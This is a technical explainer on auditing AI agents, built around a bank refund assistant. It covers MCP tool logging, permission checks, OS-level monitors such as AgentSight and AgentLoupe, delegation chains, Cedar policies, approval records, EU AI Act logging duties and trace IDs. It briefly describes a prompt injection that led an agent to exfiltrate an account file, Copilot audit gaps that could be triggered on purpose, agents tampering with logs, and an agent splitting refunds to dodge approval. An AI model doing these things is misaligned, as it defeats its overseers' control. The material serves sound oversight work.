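| For a hosted model: the full model ID, the platform, the API version and the time | Find out which changes the provider had made by then, and when the model retires |
| The finished system prompt, messages and tool results, as sent | Check whether the stranger's account number was already in the input |
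| Retrieved passages, with the document's version | See the policy as it read that day |
| The tool descriptions in force for that call | Check whether the description of the account field was ambiguous |
| Each filter's version and result, with the text before and after any change | Separate a filter's error from the model's |
| The complete output, including the tool request | Compare the account number with the one in the input |
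| The reasoning setting, any summary and the encrypted reasoning | Look for leads and rerun the call faithfully |

The bank can store a long system prompt once and save its hash with each call, provided it keeps the prompt for as long as the log. If the provider announces that it will retire the model while a complaint is open, the bank should rerun the recorded payment request before the retirement date.

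## Recording and limiting what the system does through tools

A saved model output shows the bank only the request the model generated. The software that handles the request may reject it, or change it before it reaches the payment system.

### From proposal to result

Many builders connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. According to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), MCP's main software kits had nearly half a billion downloads a month when the current version came out on July 28, 2026.

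In MCP, a client inside the harness exchanges messages with servers, each of which offers one or more tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines these messages. Before the refund, the client requests a list of tools from the bank's payment server. The server returns each tool's name, description and schema, which specifies the tool's arguments and their types. The harness gives this list to the model.

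The model then *proposes* a call to pay $240 to a particular account. The harness *parses* the proposal, meaning it separates the proposal into fields and checks them against the schema. A schema can require an account number to have the right number of digits, but a stranger's account number would also pass that check.

The *permission check* comes next. In *Agentao*, the harness returns "allow", "deny" or "prompt" for each proposal, where "prompt" means asking a person. It checks its rules in a fixed order: actions it never allows, restrictions on the current run, the rules of the application it belongs to, and general defaults. The first matching rule applies, so a broad rule that allows payments can't override a ban on payments during the current run.

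If the call passes, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, which *executes* it. The *result* comes back with a flag showing whether the tool failed. The harness passes the result to the model, often after shortening it or removing sensitive data. MCP recommends showing the model any error from the tool so that it can correct the call and try again, which means one refund may involve several calls.

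Agentao's log must contain a permission decision for every attempted tool call, and a start and an end for every call that runs. In a log like this, an auditor who finds a start with no end knows that the tool may have acted, for example by paying a refund, and then crashed before replying.

### Where a call can be refused, changed, held or reversed

The payment server can leave the refund tool off the list it sends to callers without permission to use it. If the model proposes a refund anyway, the harness, the gateway and the server can each refuse. An MCP server that refuses because the caller's permission is too narrow should name the permission required, and the client may then request broader permission. That request should have its own log entry, because it marks when the agent's authority grew.

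Software between the model and the tool can also change a call. A gateway might reduce an amount to the permitted limit, or replace a customer's name with an account number. As with the filters on the model's text, the log should contain both the original call and the changed one.

MCP recommends, but doesn't require, that a person can always deny a tool call. The current version also lets the server pause a call to ask a question. For example, a payment server would reply that it needs the user to confirm the recipient, and the client would send the original call again with the answer. The second request must have a new ID, so a log organised by request ID would appear to show two payment attempts. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) advises servers that need to link the two requests to include their own identifier in a field that the client sends back.

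An approval should apply only to the exact tool call the person saw. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant built for electricity-grid control rooms in which each approval works once, for one user, session, tool and set of arguments, and expires after five minutes by default. Under such a system, a bank clerk's approval of $240 for the customer's account could not be used to send the money to a stranger's account.

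MCP has no general command for undoing a call. Reversing a payment takes a second call, which needs its own permission and log entry, and is possible only if the payment system supports reversals. The log should also keep the original entry.

A connection that breaks before the result arrives is harder to handle. The client then has to send the call again under a new call ID, even though the first payment may have gone through. The US National Security Agency warns in its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, that MCP doesn't ensure that repeating a call has the same effect as making it once. As with the double refund described earlier, the payment tool can reject the repeat only if both calls carry the same refund ID.

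### Identity and logging in the current version

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) adapts OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user without the user's password. An authorisation server, such as the bank's login system, checks who the user is and issues a token, which the client attaches to every web request. The payment server checks that the token is valid and covers the action. It must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass tokens on. A malicious weather tool therefore can't use the token it receives to make payments.

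All of this is optional, and tools that run as local programs usually get their credentials from the machine's settings instead. Each request should also name the client program, but the program supplies that name itself, so the name is weak evidence of who made the call.

The NSA objected in May that MCP didn't define how to link a session to an identity. The July version removed sessions from the protocol. If the bank uses authorisation, its payment server can now link each request to a token, but it has no session number to show which requests belong to the same refund. MCP defines a standard place for an OpenTelemetry trace identifier, which can connect those requests if every program involved passes it on.

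The protocol includes very little guidance on logging. Clients "should" log tool use for audit purposes, but the protocol doesn't specify what to record or for how long. The July version also deprecated Logging, a feature that servers used to send log messages to clients, and directs developers to OpenTelemetry or a program's ordinary error output instead.

Many of the MCP implementations the NSA considered kept no log or recorded only minimal operational data. The NSA recommends recording the exact parameters and identities involved in every call, and a hash of the result where feasible. An auditor who learns that a bank uses MCP knows the format of its tool calls, but still has to ask whether the bank recorded them.

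### Recording at the harness, the gateway or the resource

The bank could record the refund in the harness, at the gateway or in the payment ledger, which is the resource the call acts on.

| Place | What it sees | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The model's proposals, including refused and failed ones, and the results it received | What the tool did after the call; what a script did while it ran | Whoever runs the harness; an agent that can write to the log's folder |
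| Gateway | Each call that passes through it, the caller's credentials and the decision | Calls that take another route; the conversation behind a call; the tool's effects | The gateway's administrators |
| Resource | Each change to the ledger, whatever caused it | Proposals that never reached it; the person behind a shared credential | The ledger's administrators |

The harness's log gives the fullest account of what led to the payment, but it is often the easiest log to alter. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. OpenClaw kept its logs in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete them.

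A gateway is a good place to refuse calls, but its log can leave out important details. The current version of MCP repeats the tool's name in the header of each web request so that a gateway can make decisions without reading the body. A gateway that logged only headers would record that someone called the refund tool, but not the amount or the recipient. Server developers can copy chosen arguments into the header, but MCP advises against this for personal data, which would include an account number. The bank's gateway therefore has to read the body to record the recipient.

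The ledger is the best evidence of where the money went. If the payment tool mistranslated a correct account number, the harness and the gateway would have logged the customer's account, and only the ledger would contain the stranger's. But the ledger couldn't show whether the model had first tried to pay a third account and the gateway had refused. The bank needs at least the ledger and the harness's log, ideally under different administrators.

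### The missing Copilot entries

The Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant can find and summarise a company's files. When it reads a file for an employee, the company's audit log should record a Copilot interaction, which is a different entry from the one for a person opening the file directly. On July 4, 2025, a researcher at Pistachio, a security-training company, noticed that some of the Copilot entries were missing.

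Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that whether a file access appeared in the log depended on how Copilot presented its answer. Entries could go missing by accident, and the researcher discovered the problem by chance while testing a product that used the log. An employee could also cause it deliberately to read files unnoticed.

The researcher reported the problem to Microsoft immediately. On July 7 Microsoft marked the report as one it was trying to reproduce, but by July 10 Copilot's behaviour had changed. On August 2 Microsoft told the researcher that a full fix would arrive on August 17. The researcher later learned that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem about a year earlier.

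Microsoft classified the flaw as "important", which is below "critical". It didn't assign a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability, because it would install the fix itself and customers had nothing to update. On August 14 it told the researcher that it had no plans to notify customers.

Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for a fault that disappears once the software is updated, but a gap in a log remains after the fix. A customer who knew about the gap could have looked for other evidence or stopped relying on the log for that period. Pistachio points out that some organisations depend on these logs to meet US health-privacy rules, or use them as evidence in lawsuits. The account is one side of a dispute and gives no estimate of how many entries were missing.

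Pistachio doesn't explain the technical cause. But if a log entry depends on how the assistant presents its answer, reading the file can't be enough to create one. The file store had to supply the file every time, so an entry written there would not have depended on the answer. For the same reason, the bank's ledger should record each payment in the same transaction that makes it, so that neither can happen without the other.

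An auditor can test whether the log is complete by asking the assistant to read a hundred known files, varying the wording and format of the requests, and counting the log entries. A log with only 97 entries is unreliable, even if all 97 are accurate.

### What the operating system can see

If the assistant runs a script to compare account records, the harness may log only that the script ran and succeeded, even if the script opened forty files and contacted an outside computer. A gateway for tool calls wouldn't record those actions either. But an ordinary program can't open a file or a network connection without going through the operating system, so the operating system can provide a fourth record.

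*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects this record without changing the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. One set of probes reads the agent's messages to and from the model where the agent's software encrypts and decrypts them. Another set records the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes.

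AgentSight then matches system events to model replies. It looks for programs that the agent started, directly or through other programs, and for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply. It also looks for file names, web addresses or commands from the reply that appear in the event. A second language model checks the combined record for suspicious behaviour.

In one test, an agent had to build a program from a project whose instructions led to a web page containing hidden text. The text caused the agent to read a system file listing user accounts and send it to another computer. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence and reduced 521 events to 37, and its second model identified the attack. Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without it. AgentSight slowed the tasks by 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%, an average of 2.9%.

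An agent can also cause something to happen long after it has stopped, for example by scheduling a script to run every hour. The operating system's scheduler, which the agent didn't start, would then run the script. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AgentSight would miss this because it follows only the agent's own programs and matches events that happen close together.

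AgentLoupe gives each exchange with the model a label. When the agent writes a file, the file gets that exchange's label, and so does any program that later opens or runs the file. In one test, this linked a scheduled script's network connection to the exchange that had created the script. In another, an agent wrote a malicious instruction to a file, and a separate session later followed the instruction. AgentLoupe traced the second session's command back to the first.

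The labels make AgentLoupe slow an agent more than AgentSight does. In five runs of each task, AgentLoupe slowed Claude Code by 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same machine. Bao and colleagues argued from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks, but they did not publish a side-by-side test. They also haven't measured how often labels spread to unrelated events or fail to reach related ones, so an auditor should treat a label as a strong lead rather than proof.

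Someone with full administrator rights on the machine could switch off AgentSight's probes, so Zheng and colleagues' description of the boundaries it monitors as "tamper-proof" is too strong for an audit. The bank also can't install the probes on a supplier's machines. The record contains decrypted conversations, so it needs at least as much protection as the harness's log. Even a complete record from the assistant's machine can't show what happened inside the payment system, which runs elsewhere.

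### Recording who acted for whom

Suppose the assistant, three overnight scripts and two employees all log in to the payment system as `refund-service`. The ledger then records every refund under that name, and an auditor can't tell from it which of the six issued a given refund. Comparing the ledger's timestamps with the harness's log may help, but not if two of the six were active at once.

Letting an agent use a person's account creates a similar problem. The NSA describes an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub to which a user grants blanket access. Its tools could read the user's private projects and publish material in public ones without the user realising. If GitHub's log recorded only the user's name, a reader could tell whose permission the tools had used but might think the user had acted personally. Copilot's separate type of log entry avoided this confusion when it appeared.

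The record should identify every person and agent in the chain of delegation. For example, if a clerk asks the assistant to deal with a queue of fee complaints, and the assistant starts a sub-agent for the $240 refund, the record should identify the clerk, the assistant and the sub-agent.

| Link | Permission it passes on | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk to assistant | Refund duplicate fees of up to $500 each, today only | The clerk's own login, the assistant's ID, the limits and the expiry time |
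| Assistant to sub-agent | Refund this fee, up to $240, within ten minutes | The assistant's run ID, the sub-agent's own ID, its instructions and its limits |
| Sub-agent to payment server | Make this payment | The token's ID (never the token itself), the refund ID, and the IDs of the clerk, assistant and sub-agent |
| Payment server to ledger | Enter this payment | The server's own credential, the refund ID and the same chain of IDs |

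Each permission in the chain should be no broader than the one before it, and an auditor can check this link by link. If a sub-agent had permission to pay $5,000 and the assistant that started it had a lower limit, the assistant granted too much, even if the sub-agent paid only $240.

MCP's ban on passing tokens along improves security, but the payment server must then use its own credential with the ledger. The ledger won't record the clerk's identity unless the payment server sends the chain of IDs separately. The login system and the harness should supply these IDs rather than the model, which might copy the wrong one or follow a false instruction in a document.

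Some designs already do part of this. *Agentao* records which session started each sub-agent and whether the sub-agent finished, failed or was cancelled, and it still checks each of the sub-agent's tool calls. Ge proposes giving each agent only the permissions it needs for its current subtask, with an expiry time and a signature on the data that agents exchange.

### What the checks cost

Ge measured four controls working together in the Layered Governance Architecture. The first runs code in a sandbox. The second uses a separate language model, the judge, to check whether a proposed tool call fits the user's task. The third checks signed permissions between agents, and the fourth records each call in an append-only log.

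In an end-to-end test with 100 calls, the four controls took a median of about 980 milliseconds per call. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, took about 966 of those. The other three together took about 18 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent making sure the log entry had reached the disk. A builder who finds layered checks too slow can therefore save more time by speeding up the judge than by cutting back on the log.

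The delay also depends on how long the judge's reply is allowed to be. In a separate test with a different judge, limiting the reply to 10 tokens instead of 50 cut the median delay from 1,981 to 303 milliseconds and barely changed how many attacks the judge caught. Even that would be too slow for payment agents that make decisions in under 200 milliseconds.

The system blocked 48 of the 50 malicious calls and 8 of the 50 legitimate ones. With so few calls, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to over 99%, and the true rate of false alarms from 7% to 29%.

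False alarms matter more in real use, where most calls are legitimate. If 100 of every 10,000 calls were malicious, a system with the measured rates would stop 96 of them and 1,584 legitimate calls. Staff who had to review about 16 false alarms for every real attack might start approving calls without reading them.

The test is good evidence about where the system spends its time, at least on Ge's hardware and with that judge, but much weaker evidence about safety. The judge blocked every call that was blocked, so the results don't show whether the sandbox or the signed permissions would stop an attack the judge missed. GPT-4o-mini had also generated the test calls, which may have made them easier for it to classify. When Ge wrote 30 new calls to fool the judges, GPT-4o-mini caught only half.

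The judge would probably have allowed the bank's mistaken refund. Its input is the task and the proposed call, so it can't distinguish a $240 refund to a stranger from one to the customer unless that input shows who owns the receiving account. A fixed rule could compare the receiving account with the one that paid the fee, without a language model.

Fixed rules can be much faster, taking 12 to 16 milliseconds per request in Mylonas and colleagues' system. Across 1,416 runs with four models, the assistant never took an action that required approval without getting it. When the researchers removed the control layer, one of the models took such actions without approval in all 45 runs that called for them.

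Those 1,416 runs repeated the same 118 tasks, and the actions that required approval only started simulations and forecasts. The results show that the software enforced its rules whichever model proposed the actions, but not that people approved the right actions. For the refund, the bank could use a fixed rule to check the recipient and the amount, and send a call to a judge only when no fixed rule can settle it.

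## Recording who allowed what

The governance layer deals with two kinds of permission. Software permits or refuses each payment while the assistant is running. People at the bank decide, often months earlier, which version of the assistant may go live and which rules the software will apply, such as one that compares the receiving account with the account that paid the fee. An auditor needs records of both kinds of permission, because the software may have correctly applied a rule that nobody approved.

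### How a policy engine checks one refund

A policy engine is a program that compares a request with written rules and returns a decision. AWS's refund rule is written in Cedar, which has its own policy engine. Open Policy Agent is another common choice. The rules are separate from the payment tool's code, so the bank can review and change them without modifying the tool.

A request to Cedar specifies who wants to act, the action, the thing acted on and the circumstances. Here the assistant wants to issue a refund through the payment server, and the circumstances are the amount and the two account numbers. Suppose the bank has added a second rule.

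| Rule | Effect | Condition | $240 to the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Permit | The amount is under $500 | Condition met |
| R2 | Forbid | The receiving account differs from the one that paid the fee | Condition met |

The engine tests both rules. R2 overrides R1 because R2 forbids the payment, so the engine returns "deny" and the ID of the deciding rule, R2. The gateway should log that ID with the full request and the version of the rules.

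Cedar uses only the values it receives, so the gateway has to get the fee-paying account from the bank's fee records. If the gateway took both account numbers from the model's tool request, the model could supply the stranger's number twice, and Cedar would permit the payment.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Even a good rule can miss a harmful series of actions if the engine checks each one separately. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of a bank agent that reads a customer's account and then changes a saved payee. The rules may permit each step, but together the steps could redirect the customer's money. If large refunds need a person's approval, an agent could also avoid that rule by splitting a $1,200 refund into five credits of $240.

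Tallam proposes two remedies. One is to track what the agent has done in the current session, so that, for example, once it reads a confidential document it loses permission to send messages outside the company. The other is to require approval for an effect instead of a particular tool. Any action that pays out money would then need approval, whether the agent calls it a refund, a credit or a change of entitlement.

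Taken literally, the second remedy would require a person to review every $5 refund. A bank that wants to keep its $500 threshold has to add up the payments. A total for one session may not be enough, because the harness might start a new session for each complaint. A total for each customer and each receiving account would be harder to get around.

Existing engines don't remember earlier requests, and Tallam argues that passing them the session's history each time causes errors and delays. But in practice Tallam suggests something fairly similar, which is to keep an existing engine and put software around it that handles the history. The bank could use a small program to store the running total and include it in each request to Cedar. The program would have to update the total before the next decision to avoid the shared-budget problem described earlier. The log would also have to include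 the total, since an auditor couldn't repeat the decision without it.

### Delegated authority in the Five-Plane architecture

Tallam's design, published in June 2026, puts all decisions in one component, the reasoning plane. Four other planes carry them out using a company's existing security systems. For a refund, the identity plane might issue a short-lived credential, and the network plane might allow a connection only to the payment server. The endpoint plane would check the machine running the action, and the data plane would limit which customer records the assistant could read. The action doesn't go ahead if the policy requires confirmation from a plane that can't do its part.

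The reasoning plane considers the whole chain of people and agents behind a request. It enforces the rule that nobody can pass on more than they have. If Kᵢ is the set of permissions that member i of the chain has, then:

Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ

Before each action, the software removes expired permissions and keeps only those that every member still has:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Suppose a clerk can read fee records, issue refunds and change payees. The clerk passes the first two permissions to the assistant, which passes only the refund permission to a sub-agent. K* then contains only the refund permission.

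The intersection matters when permissions expire, even though the last set in the chain is already the smallest. Suppose the clerk delegates at 9:00 for an hour, and the assistant delegates at 9:50 for half an hour. Tallam's rules allow this because the second period is shorter than the first. The sub-agent's permission would last until 10:20, but the clerk's expires at 10:00. From then on, K* is empty and the software refuses the refund.

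Each delegator signs the permissions it passes on, so a sub-agent can't add to them undetected. Someone who steals a delegator's signing key could still forge a delegation.

Tallam says that an agent serving one customer cannot exercise authority over another customer's account. This restriction wouldn't have prevented the bank's mistake, because paying money into a stranger's account requires no authority over that account. To prevent it, the refund permission would have to specify the receiving account. Tallam's format allows this, since each permission can include conditions on the action.

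### Six responses besides yes and no

A plain "deny" is often too blunt. Tallam's design adds six other responses, which the software can use at up to seven points in a run, from when the agent forms a plan to when the system seals the record.

| Response | What happens | Example for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The run stops until a condition holds or a time limit passes, then continues | Wait for a fresh check of the clerk's permission |
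| Escalate | A person or a system with more authority decides | Ask a clerk to compare the two account numbers |
| Narrow | The run continues with fewer permissions | After the assistant reads the customer's file, stop it from changing payees |
| Modify | The software changes the action before it takes effect | Replace the account number with a code that only the payment server can translate |
| Defer | The action waits for a condition until a deadline, then the engine decides again | Wait until the ledger confirms the second charge |
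| Rollback | The run returns to an earlier point and the software reverses what effects it can | Ask the payment system to reverse the refund |

Pause and defer differ mainly in what happens when time runs out. A paused run continues after the timeout, so a payment paused at the last check could go out without the answer it was waiting for. With defer, the engine has to make a new decision, which is safer for payments.

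Tallam treats a completed payment as irreversible and would require a person to approve each one first. The $240 refund would therefore have reached a clerk. If the clerk's screen had shown only "Refund $240, duplicate fee", the clerk would probably have approved it. Tallam acknowledges that people given too little context start approving everything, but leaves the design of the approval request to others.

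### What Tallam tested

Tallam built the component that makes decisions and tested it in isolation. In 5,000 random delegation chains, it always calculated the correct K*. It also rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the delegator didn't have. In replays of two attacks, it removed an agent's permission to send messages outside the company after the agent read confidential data, and it refused a sub-agent's attempt to write data without permission.

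With 32 rules, the average decision took 5 to 15 microseconds, depending on chain length. Chains of four members took less time than chains of one, so part of the variation is probably noise. The figures exclude the work of the other four planes. Tallam expects that issuing a credential would take tens of milliseconds and that detailed checks on data could take seconds.

These results show that the program follows its own definitions. Tallam simulated the agent and the four planes, and has not tested the design with a live agent on a benchmark such as AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. Until someone runs such a test, there is no good estimate of how many attacks the design would stop or how many legitimate actions it would block.

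The design also needs support from the software it governs. Harnesses generally allow a check just before a tool call, but few let outside software inspect the agent's plan. A bank whose harness allows only the check before a tool call would cover one of Tallam's seven points. It could still use the delegation chain and the detailed record, but it couldn't stop a harmful plan before the first step. No current policy language supports all the features the design needs, and Tallam has not designed one that does.

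### Approvals as logged events

The reasons for a rule such as R1 are usually in an email or meeting minutes. Ojewale and colleagues define three types of event to bring such decisions into the audit trail. An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or the release of a model version. A risk waiver allows an exception to a normal control, for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a person's statement that, for example, a licence covers the intended use. The signed reports that hardware produces are also called attestations, but they are unrelated.

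Each event includes the name of the person responsible, their reasons, any limits, links to supporting documents, and the IDs of the model, dataset or deployment it applies to. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small Python library that lets a manager enter this information at a command line. The library adds it to the file that holds the training and deployment events, and links the entries with hashes so that later changes are detectable. An auditor can then filter the file by deployment and read in order what changed and who allowed it.

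An approval for the refund assistant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event ID and time | `approval-0417`, 5 October 2026, 14:12 UTC |
| Type | Approval |
| Person responsible | Head of payment operations, identified by staff login |
| Model | `claude-opus-5`, through Anthropic's API |
| Deployment | `refund-assistant-prod-12` |
| Configuration | One hash covering the system prompt, tool descriptions, harness version and gateway rules |
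| Scope | Refunds of duplicate fees to retail customers, under $500 each |
| Conditions | Pay only the account that paid the fee; a person reviews 50 refunds a week |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027 |
| Reason | Passed the refund tests; the remaining risk is acceptable below $500 |
| Supporting documents | Test report 88; risk assessment 31 |

The basic format that Ojewale and colleagues propose has no separate field for the configuration, so the bank would put the hash in the field for further details. Without the hash, the approval would cover only a model and a deployment name, and someone could rewrite the gateway rules while the approval still looked current.

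An auditor investigating the refund would first compare this hash with that of the configuration in use that day. If they differ, somebody changed the assistant after its approval, and the log should contain an event for the change. If they match, the auditor can read the approved rules. The approval limits payments to the account that paid the fee, but the bank's original gateway rule had no such condition. The head of payment operations therefore approved a limit that the software didn't enforce, and the auditor can ask who was supposed to check the gateway rule against the approval. If the approval had also lacked this condition, the auditor would instead ask why the risk assessment didn't cover payments to other accounts.

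Waivers need the same precision. Suppose the bank is short of staff and suspends the weekly review for two weeks. If the log records the waiver and its dates, an auditor can tell that the reviews missing in those two weeks were authorised, and that a review missing in the third week broke the bank's own rule.

Any edit changes the hash, so even correcting the assistant's greeting would invalidate the approval. If managers have to approve dozens of trivial edits, they may stop reading them. The bank could let a team leader approve changes to wording, but let only the head of payment operations approve changes to tools, rules or the model. Every change would still go into the log.

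The format can also support automatic checks. For high-risk systems, Ojewale and colleagues suggest requiring an approval event before any event that records a completed deployment. An auditor could then search for deployments that break this rule. The researchers offer their library as a demonstration and call for studies of how organisations use such records. They also caution that the order of events in a trail is not enough to prove that one caused another.

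### What EU law and the standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

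In the text adopted in 2024, two other articles require providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose. The period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

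None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The logging duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, according to *Article 12*, published online by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

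Annex III includes credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes, but not fee refunds. The bank's assistant would therefore probably fall outside these duties unless the bank also used it to assess loan applicants.

For most high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify which events to record or in what format, and it doesn't mention approvals. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests complying by keeping logs of the model's use, records of training experiments, dataset versions and an ID for each run that produces a model. A bank could keep all of these technical records without recording who approved its refund rule.

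The retention rules also leave gaps. They cover only logs under a company's own control, so neither the provider nor the deployer has to keep a log that only their cloud supplier holds. Six months may be too short for approvals. An approval from January could still be in force in November, but if the bank had deleted it in July, an auditor checking a November refund wouldn't find it.

Standards may eventually supply more detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. The German standards body DIN dates the standard 2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but still labels the European version a final draft. An earlier listing, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gave 14 June 2027 as the European publication date, which would leave companies less than six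 months before the first duties start.

A second draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), builds on the international standard and connects it to Article 12. Companies that follow the finished version should be legally presumed to comply. The May draft has sections on choosing events, storing and protecting logs, and detecting substantial modifications. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft uses risk management to identify which events a system should log. Two banks with different risk assessments could therefore both follow it and keep different logs. None of the draft's section headings mentions approvals or waivers.

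In the United States, NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework calls for records that support oversight and investigation, as Ojewale and colleagues explain. The framework is voluntary and doesn't set a log format or a retention period.

### Connecting the approval to the running system

A sceptic could object that all this adds paperwork. If the head of payment operations signs a careful approval but the engineers deploy something else, the approval gives a false impression of control. The refund case supports this objection, because the approval contained the right condition and the money still went to a stranger.

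One reply is that the bank should enforce and record each decision with the same mechanism. The deployment software could refuse any configuration whose hash isn't in a current approval. The gateway could read the $500 limit and the expiry date directly from the approval, so the assistant would lose access to the payment tool on 31 January unless someone renewed the approval. Each payment decision would include the approval's ID. If the head of payment operations approved a limit that the gateway had no rule to enforce, the deployment software could reject the approval as incomplete.

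Tallam designed the Five-Plane architecture on this principle. The component that makes a decision also creates its record, which contains the delegation chain, the decision, the rules that produced it, the result from each plane and links to related records. The same inputs produce the same decision, so an auditor should be able to rerun the decision and get the same answer. However, a decision can also depend on what happened earlier in the session, and Tallam's record has no field for this. The auditor would have to reconstruct the session from earlier records, or the bank could add the field.

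If one mechanism handles both control and recording, a single fault can affect both. An attacker who takes over the policy engine can permit a payment and record a false reason for it. Rerunning the decision might expose the false record, but only if the attacker can't also alter the stored rules and inputs. Tallam therefore wants the protection of the records to depend on something outside the engine. The bank could look for refunds that bypassed the gateway by checking that every refund in the ledger has a matching decision.

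Software can't enforce some parts of an approval. It can check that test report 88 exists and that its hash hasn't changed, but a person still has to judge whether the tests were good enough. Tallam also warns that many companies have never written down the rules their staff follow and underestimate the work of doing so. For example, before the bank can enforce its rule on recipients, someone has to notice that every clerk already follows it and write it down.

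## Designing the log and joining records from every layer

More log entries won't help an auditor find out where the $240 went if none of them includes the receiving account. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that detailed logs don't always provide enough evidence. The bank will do better if it starts with the questions an auditor will ask and then chooses the fields that answer them.

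### From audit questions to log entries

Each audit question has to be precise enough to answer from a record. A programmer can work out from "Did each refund go to the account that paid the fee?" that the log needs the account numbers for both the payment and the refund, whereas "What did the assistant do?" is too vague to work from.

The bank then lists the events that would answer each question and assigns each event to the layer that records it directly. Second-hand records can be wrong. For example, *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) notes that an agent's log may contain a shell command that the machine never ran, because the log records what the agent's software reported. Likewise, a harness entry that a refund succeeded is second-hand, so the bank should use the ledger to establish where the money went.

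Finally, the bank chooses the identifiers that join the events.

| Question | Event to record | Who sees it first-hand | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the money go? | Ledger entry | The payment system | Refund ID, trace ID |
| Which rule permitted the payment? | Policy decision | Governance layer | Refund ID, trace ID, approval ID |
| What had the model read when it chose the account? | Model call, with its full input and output | Tool-orchestration layer | Trace ID, response ID, deployment ID |
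| Which model version and system prompt were in use? | Each change to the configuration | Model layer | Deployment ID, configuration hash |
| Which server and settings produced the reply? | Completion of the model call | Runtime layer | Response ID, machine ID |
| What software had that server loaded? | Signed start-up report | Hardware layer | Machine ID |

Before anyone writes code, the bank can test this design by checking that an auditor could start at the ledger entry and reach every other row by following shared identifiers. The hardware's signed report doesn't identify the refund, but the ledger's trace ID leads to the model call, the call's response ID leads to the server, and the server's machine ID leads to the report. If the runtime layer left out the machine ID, the auditor couldn't connect the report to the refund.

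The log includes a refund ID as well as a trace ID because a trace covers only one request. If the connection breaks and a clerk retries the refund the next morning, the bank will have two traces with the same refund ID.

Several published designs can help find gaps in such a table. Wang and colleagues treat permissions as a separate kind of information, which an agent's name doesn't supply. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) warns that different chains of delegation can leave identical ordinary logs, so the chain needs its own field. The format in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) includes the text that the approver saw, which would reveal whether the bank's clerk was shown an account number. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) links each tool call to a session, a plan and a permission token, so an investigator could find every call that used a certain permission after the agent's plan changed.

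### How a trace identifier travels

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the organisation that sets standards for the web, defines the common format. A program adds a line called `traceparent` to each web request it sends:

`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two digits give the format version. The next 32 characters are the trace ID, which stays the same for the whole trace, and the next 16 identify the span that made this call. The final digits indicate whether the caller may have recorded its own part.

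When the customer's message arrives, the harness creates a random trace ID and opens a span. It puts the trace ID and the span's ID in its request to the gateway. The gateway opens its own span with the harness's span as the parent, then puts the same trace ID and its own span ID in its request to the payment server. Each program sends its spans to storage separately. Software later groups the spans by trace ID and uses the parent IDs to arrange them as a tree.

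MCP calls carry the same information in a field called `_meta`, and Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that the July version would standardize the key names. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the project's Ruby software development kit delivers the identifier to the server unchanged, but the server's developer still has to connect it to a tracing system.

A lost identifier usually causes no error. Under W3C's rules, a program that receives no `traceparent`, or one it can't read, starts a new trace. The bank then has two traces that each look complete, with nothing to show that they belong together.

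This often happens at queues. Suppose the payment server puts refunds in a queue and another program processes them a minute later, after the web request that carried the identifier has ended. According to the monitoring company Dynatrace, messaging systems and routers didn't automatically forward the older, non-standard tracing headers. The bank should test whether its own messaging systems and routers forward the standard one. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can put the identifier inside the message and restore it on receipt.

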